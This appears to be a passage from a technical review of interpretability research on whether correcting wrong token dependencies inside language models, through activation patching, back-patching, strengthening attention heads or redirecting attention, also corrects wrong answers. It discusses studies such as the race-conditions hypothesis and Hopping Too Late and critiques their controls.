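When a question asks what a word refers to, missing knowledge may instead cause the faulty dependency. In "The nurse put the scalpel in the autoclave because it was not sterile," a reader who does not know that an autoclave sterilises instruments might think "it" refers to the autoclave. A model with the same gap could make the same wrong link and give the wrong answer because of it. Teaching the model what an autoclave does would still be a more lasting remedy than correcting the link in one sentence.

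More than one of these explanations can apply to a single wrong answer, and it may be hard to tell them apart by examining the model's internals. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures in following instructions, programming and mathematics by tracing which tokens and components contributed to the wrong output. The paper reports some regularities, such as differences in what early and late layers do, but no single structural measure clearly separated the failures into groups. It analyzes only 23 of them in detail, so a larger sample might still reveal distinct types.

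## Does correcting a dependency correct the answer?

Observation alone can rarely distinguish these explanations, but correcting the dependency can. If a wrong dependency caused an error, correcting that dependency should also correct the answer. This is a stricter test than changing links in BERT, as Tucker and colleagues did, because the output has to change from wrong to right.

Most attempts use activation patching. A researcher copies an activation from one run, layer or position into another, and the model continues from there.

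### A race between two processes

Lepori and colleagues used patching to find out why Gemma 2 9B sometimes misreads a word like "bank" even when the text makes its meaning clear. They call their explanation the race-conditions hypothesis, after the software problem in which two processes run in parallel but the result is right only if a particular one finishes first.

Here, one process adds the context to the activation at "bank", and the other carries information from "bank" to the question's tokens. The hypothesis is that the question's tokens take in information from the word only in a limited range of layers, and that errors occur when the word's activation doesn't include the context by the end of that range.

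The hypothesis is that the question's tokens take in information from the word only during a limited window of layers, and that errors occur when the word's activation isn't ready before that window closes.

Each test prompt contains a subject such as "bank", a cue that settles what is true of it, and a yes/no question. The researchers built three datasets:

| Dataset | Question pairs | Example of a cue | Distractor sentences in the main test | Accuracy before any repair (%) |
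|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 120 | "I am holding a fishing rod" | 3 | 50.0 |
| Facts | 741 | Egypt's capital has changed from Cairo to Beirut | 1 | 49.0 |
| Gender | 240 | "The soldier is somebody's grandfather" | 1 | 85.0 |

Every question is paired with one that has the opposite answer. In the fishing rod example, the model should answer "yes" to "Is it a geographical feature?" and "no" to "Is it a financial institution?" It scores only if it gets both right, so random answers score 25 per cent and a model that always answers "yes" scores zero.

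The distractors are random sentences from Wikipedia, placed before or after the cue. The model did almost perfectly without them, and much worse as their number rose to five. For the main tests, the researchers looked for a number and arrangement of distractors that brought accuracy close to 50 per cent, so that it had room to rise or fall. Accuracy stayed well above that for gender, where a repair could add at most 15 points.

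The 120 pairs on ambiguous words come from 20 words, each with two cues and three random sets of distractors. They therefore provide less independent evidence than 120 pairs with different words would.

### When the question reads the word

The peak in attention to the subject in the middle layers is the weakest evidence for a window. The point where the answer becomes readable, around layer 20, is somewhat better evidence. To find it, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the last position's activation at every layer and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". The raw scores favoured "no" in the first half of the model and "yes" in the second, whatever the right answer was, so they looked for the layer where right and wrong runs began to differ.

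They also examined the ambiguous word itself by copying its activation into the prompt "Tell me about X X X", in place of the Xs, and having the model describe it. When the text was about a ribbon, the model described "bow" as a weapon at layer 6 and as a decorative knot at layer 8. Distractors delayed the right description, as the hypothesis predicts. In some of the failures, however, the right meaning didn't appear at any layer. A race doesn't explain those cases well, because the context never arrived.

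Removing attention gives causal evidence. In blocks of five layers, the researchers stopped all other tokens from attending to the cue by setting those attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. This lowered accuracy, while doing the same to the distractors raised it. Both effects disappeared about halfway through the model, close to the layer where the answer became readable.

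So the model has to take in the context early. But this experiment doesn't show that the drop in accuracy came from breaking the link between the cue and "bank", because the question's tokens also lost direct access to the cue.

### Putting a better activation in place

Patching can target the activation at "bank" alone. Lepori and colleagues tried three versions:

1. In cross-patching, they ran the prompt without distractors and copied the activation at "bank" into the same layer of the run with distractors.
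2. In back-patching, they used only the prompt with distractors. They copied the activation at "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the right meaning would be available sooner.
3. In frozen back-patching, they also held the copied activation constant in every layer between the two, so that it received no further processing.

All three raised accuracy on all three datasets. For ambiguous words, back-patching raised it from 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The frozen version gave similar gains, so the benefit doesn't come mainly from extra processing of the word. Adding random noise to the activation instead helped only slightly.

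The ambiguous-word results are more convincing than most patching results because the patch can't supply the answer directly. "Bank" comes before the question, so in a decoder its activation is the same for both questions in a pair and can't contain "yes" or "no". Patching it can change the answer only through later tokens that attend to it, whereas a patch at the last position could insert the answer itself.

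The size of the gain is harder to trust, because the researchers searched over layers separately for each question pair and counted the pair as corrected if any combination worked. If each of 100 combinations independently had a 1 per cent chance of correcting a pair by accident, the search would correct about 63 per cent of the wrong pairs without repairing any dependency.

The noise baseline only partly addresses this objection. It allowed about 200 attempts per pair, so it controls for the number of tries. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 1 or 5 per cent of each entry in the activation, so the noisy vector was almost the same as the original. Replacing an activation with one from another layer probably changes it much more. A better control would make random changes as large as those replacements make.

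*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes such a control for a different patching experiment, on school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. In about 65,000 patches that had produced the right answer, the control turned each copied activation in a random direction but kept its length. The model still gave the right answer in 20.7 per cent of cases. The content of the activation clearly mattered, but the model answered correctly after large random changes often enough that a search over many layers needs this kind of check.

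Using the same two layers for every question avoids the search. On ambiguous words, many fixed pairs gave modest gains, but none matched the full search's 30-point gain. Copying late activations into the earliest layers often lowered accuracy. Lepori and colleagues infer that different questions need different layers. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if some corrections were accidental, so the modest gains from fixed layers are a safer estimate of the repair's effect.

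They acknowledge that the repair isn't practical, because someone has to know in advance which word to patch and which layers to use. They also say their explanation doesn't cover errors caused by missing knowledge.

The main results held in Llama 2 13B and, for ambiguous words only, in Gemma 2 2B. In the smaller Gemma model, the window closed around layer 10 instead of layer 20, but both layers are near the midpoint of their models. If the window grows with depth, a deeper model has more layers to settle a word's meaning and may make fewer errors of this kind.

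### Questions that need two steps

Back-patching comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, then retrieve the name of his spouse, Yoko Ono.

They examined errors only where the model could complete both steps separately, which largely rules out missing knowledge as the cause. They also removed prompts that the model could complete by a shortcut, such as answering "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

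"John Lennon" usually became readable at "Imagine" in the early layers, and "Yoko Ono" became readable at the last position in later layers. Biran and colleagues suspected that errors occur when the first step finishes too late, because the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second step. Copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one lets the model process it again using the early layers' knowledge.

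The table shows the average layer at which the intermediate answer ("John Lennon") first became readable, and the share of errors that back-patching could correct:

| Model | Layer, right answers | Layer, wrong answers | Corrected by patching at "Imagine" (%) | Corrected by patching at the last position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
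| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

These percentages again count an error as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, but Biran and colleagues report no noise baseline. They describe the method as a form of analysis, not a practical way to improve answers.

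The layer at which the intermediate answer appears also supports the explanation less clearly than the corrections do. If lateness caused the errors, the intermediate answer should appear later in the wrong runs than in the correct ones. It did in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, and one of those, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest rate of correction.

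*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation, in which back-patching makes up for weak recall in the early layers. A deeper activation makes the model more likely to recall "Yoko Ono", whether or not the first step was late. Back-patching would help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

Extra computation could also explain why back-patching helps. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) controls for this in models that process both images and text by comparing the gain from back-patching image tokens with the gain from back-patching equivalent text. Back-patching image tokens usually helped more. In factual recall, however, the gains were minimal for Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and the text control did better in over half of the cases.

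Many two-step errors may not come from a single badly timed dependency. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes training runs in which models barely learned to answer two-step questions without written reasoning, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The largest models did somewhat better than guessing, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

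Lepori and colleagues suggest adding recurrent connections so that the early layers of later tokens can draw on the late layers of earlier ones. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, cites evidence that letting lower layers attend to higher ones improves answers to multi-step questions. Such access would help with late context, but also with weak early recall.

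### Swapping one word for another

In a simpler experiment, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries. During a question about Italy, they replaced the activation at "Italy" with the activation at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when they did it in the lower layers, but had no effect in the top third of the layers.

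The transformer's design already prevents the final-layer activation at "Italy" from affecting a decoder's answer. This experiment shows that the same can be true of many layers below it. A wrong link that appears at "Italy" only in those layers would not have caused the answer.

The boundary depends on the task, though. When Ben Artzy and Schwartz replaced the activations of all earlier tokens with random vectors, models could still do the capitals task if the replacement was limited to about the top 30 per cent of layers. For simple sums, the limit was the top 10 per cent. Removing attention from the upper layers reduced accuracy on sums to chance, whichever layer the removal started from, while on other tasks it barely affected some models. A late dependency may therefore be essential to the answer in some tasks but not in others.

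Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, found a similar boundary for a relation between clauses. They gave LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". The correct word is "able", or "unable" if "yet" replaces "so". Other sentences reversed this pattern, such as "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", so the models couldn't rely on the connecting word alone.

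In LLaMA, copying the activation at "yet" into the position of "so" flipped the answer when done in early to middle layers, but not in higher ones. At the last position, swapping a layer's output had little effect in the lower layers and began to flip the answer around layer 15 of 32. By that layer, the information had apparently moved from the connecting word to the last position.

Bhattacharyya and Wein patched only sentences that the model had answered correctly, and their test set had just 30 examples. The results show that the model uses the connecting word and that a wrong activation at that word is enough to produce a wrong answer, but not that this causes the model's own errors.

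*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) extends patching between contexts to a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The influence of the copied activations grew through the model's 64 layers, and the late ones determined the output almost completely. Late changes may still not matter at earlier words, because a late activation is only certain to affect the output if it is at the position that produces it. The experiment also swapped contexts instead of repairing mistakes, so it doesn't replicate the race-conditions tests.

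### Breaking an answer is easier than repairing it

Results from correct answers may not apply to wrong ones. If an answer needs three dependencies, damaging any one of them can make it wrong, but correcting one can fix it only if the other two are right.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, because the model chose its words partly at random. Akarlar copied activations from right runs into wrong runs of the same prompt, and from wrong runs into right ones, just after the first generated token, and compared the effects of the two directions.

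Patching made 21 of 24 correct runs wrong but corrected only 8 of 24 wrong runs, with each count taken at the layer where patching had that effect most often. Rerunning the same prompt gave a correct answer 10.4 per cent of the time, so patching corrected wrong runs more often than chance. Averaged over all layers, it made 68.5 per cent of correct runs wrong and corrected 16 per cent of wrong runs.

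The test used only eight prompts and a small model. It also patched the run after the text already contained a right or wrong first word, which may make correction harder. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a successful corruption as evidence that the reverse repair would work.

A repair can also damage answers that were already right. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on calendar questions. The model was right 96 per cent of the time when asked to move forward once from a given day, but 36 per cent when asked to do so twice. Serval learned an operation that shifted the day in the activations for one-step questions. The operation lowered overall accuracy on two-step questions without an introductory sentence because it made too many right answers wrong.

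### Reliable and unreliable components

Some errors may depend less on any one token than on how the model weighs its components. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, close brackets in computer code. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three closing brackets, which these models can write as a single token.

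All seven models were always right when the code needed one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. Some attention heads favoured the right token much more reliably than others. One head in CodeLlama 7B was right almost every time, while the full model was right 96 per cent of the time on average.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have reliable components, but that unreliable ones outweigh them. Suppose a reliable head adds 1 to the score of the right token, while several unreliable components together add 1.5 to the score of a wrong one. The model then picks the wrong token. Doubling the reliable head's contribution would raise the right token's score to 2, and the model would pick that token instead.

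They ranked the heads on training examples and multiplied the output of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent with three and four brackets. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100 per cent, except the smallest GPT-2 with four brackets.

Dong and colleagues found that the same parameters can encode both right and wrong dependencies, which suggests that strengthening a component will correct some answers and make others wrong. Rai and colleagues limited this problem by favouring heads that were reliable across several bracket counts. When they strengthened 20 heads, the share of general programming problems that Llama 2 7B solved rose from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent, while the shares for CodeLlama and Pythia 6.9B changed by less than one percentage point.

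The method produced smaller gains in arithmetic. Pythia's accuracy in multiplication rose from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent, but GPT-2 XL stayed at zero in addition, and Llama 3 8B gained between 0.1 and 6 points. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial bracket examples may exaggerate the benefit.

These repairs changed how strongly the heads contributed to the output, but didn't correct what the heads read from other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave an accuracy of about 100 per cent, but also strengthening five heads that act before the last position reduced it to 4 per cent. So the bracket errors are better evidence for competition between components than for wrong dependencies between tokens.

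### Redirecting attention to the right token

The best evidence that correcting a dependency can correct an answer comes from *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of mistake, where a user changes a preference during a conversation and the model later answers with the old one. In one example, a user switches from visual learning to reading and afterwards mentions the old choice as out of date, but Qwen2.5-7B still answers "visual".

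A probe on the final-layer activation at the answer position assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent even when Qwen gave an old one, so the information had reached that position. But after adjusting for prompt length, the share of attention going to old values was 19.4 percentage points larger in wrong answers than in right ones.

Guo and colleagues changed this attention directly. In selected heads at the last position, they added a number β to the attention scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted it from those of the old values' tokens. If the current value has a weight of 0.2, the old values 0.6 together and all other tokens 0.2, then with β = 1 the softmax changes these weights to about 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21.

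In five models, they adjusted β for each prompt until attention reached a chosen ratio or β hit a limit. In two others, they used the same β throughout. They also tried stating the current value in a reminder before the question:

| Model | Old-value errors corrected | Original accuracy (%) | With redirected attention (%) | With reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 678 of 711 | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
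| Llama 3.2 3B | 514 of 541 | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 395 of 467 | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 564 of 674 | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 407 of 455 | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed β | 208 of 487 | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fixed β | 13 of 491 | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

With an adjusted β, the repair corrected about 90 per cent of the old-value errors and kept at least 98 per cent of the answers that were already right. The researchers chose the heads and settings before testing rather than tuning them to each question. The gains were larger than any from changing random heads or positions, and reversing the intervention lowered accuracy.

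This largely supports the counterfactual claim that the model would have answered correctly if the dependency had been right. But the researchers supplied the most important information, using a program written for the format of the conversations to identify the current value and specify where the intervention should direct attention. The repair also failed almost completely in Qwen2.5-14B despite succeeding in other models, although the fixed β may be part of the reason.

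In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the updated value with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8 per cent of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7 per cent of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. Even if a dependency is correct at one point in the text, a competing one can override it before the model answers.

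Larger models make related errors on more complex records. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state of logs with 2,048 operations, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. Guo and colleagues could redirect attention only in open models, so it isn't clear whether the same fault causes these errors.
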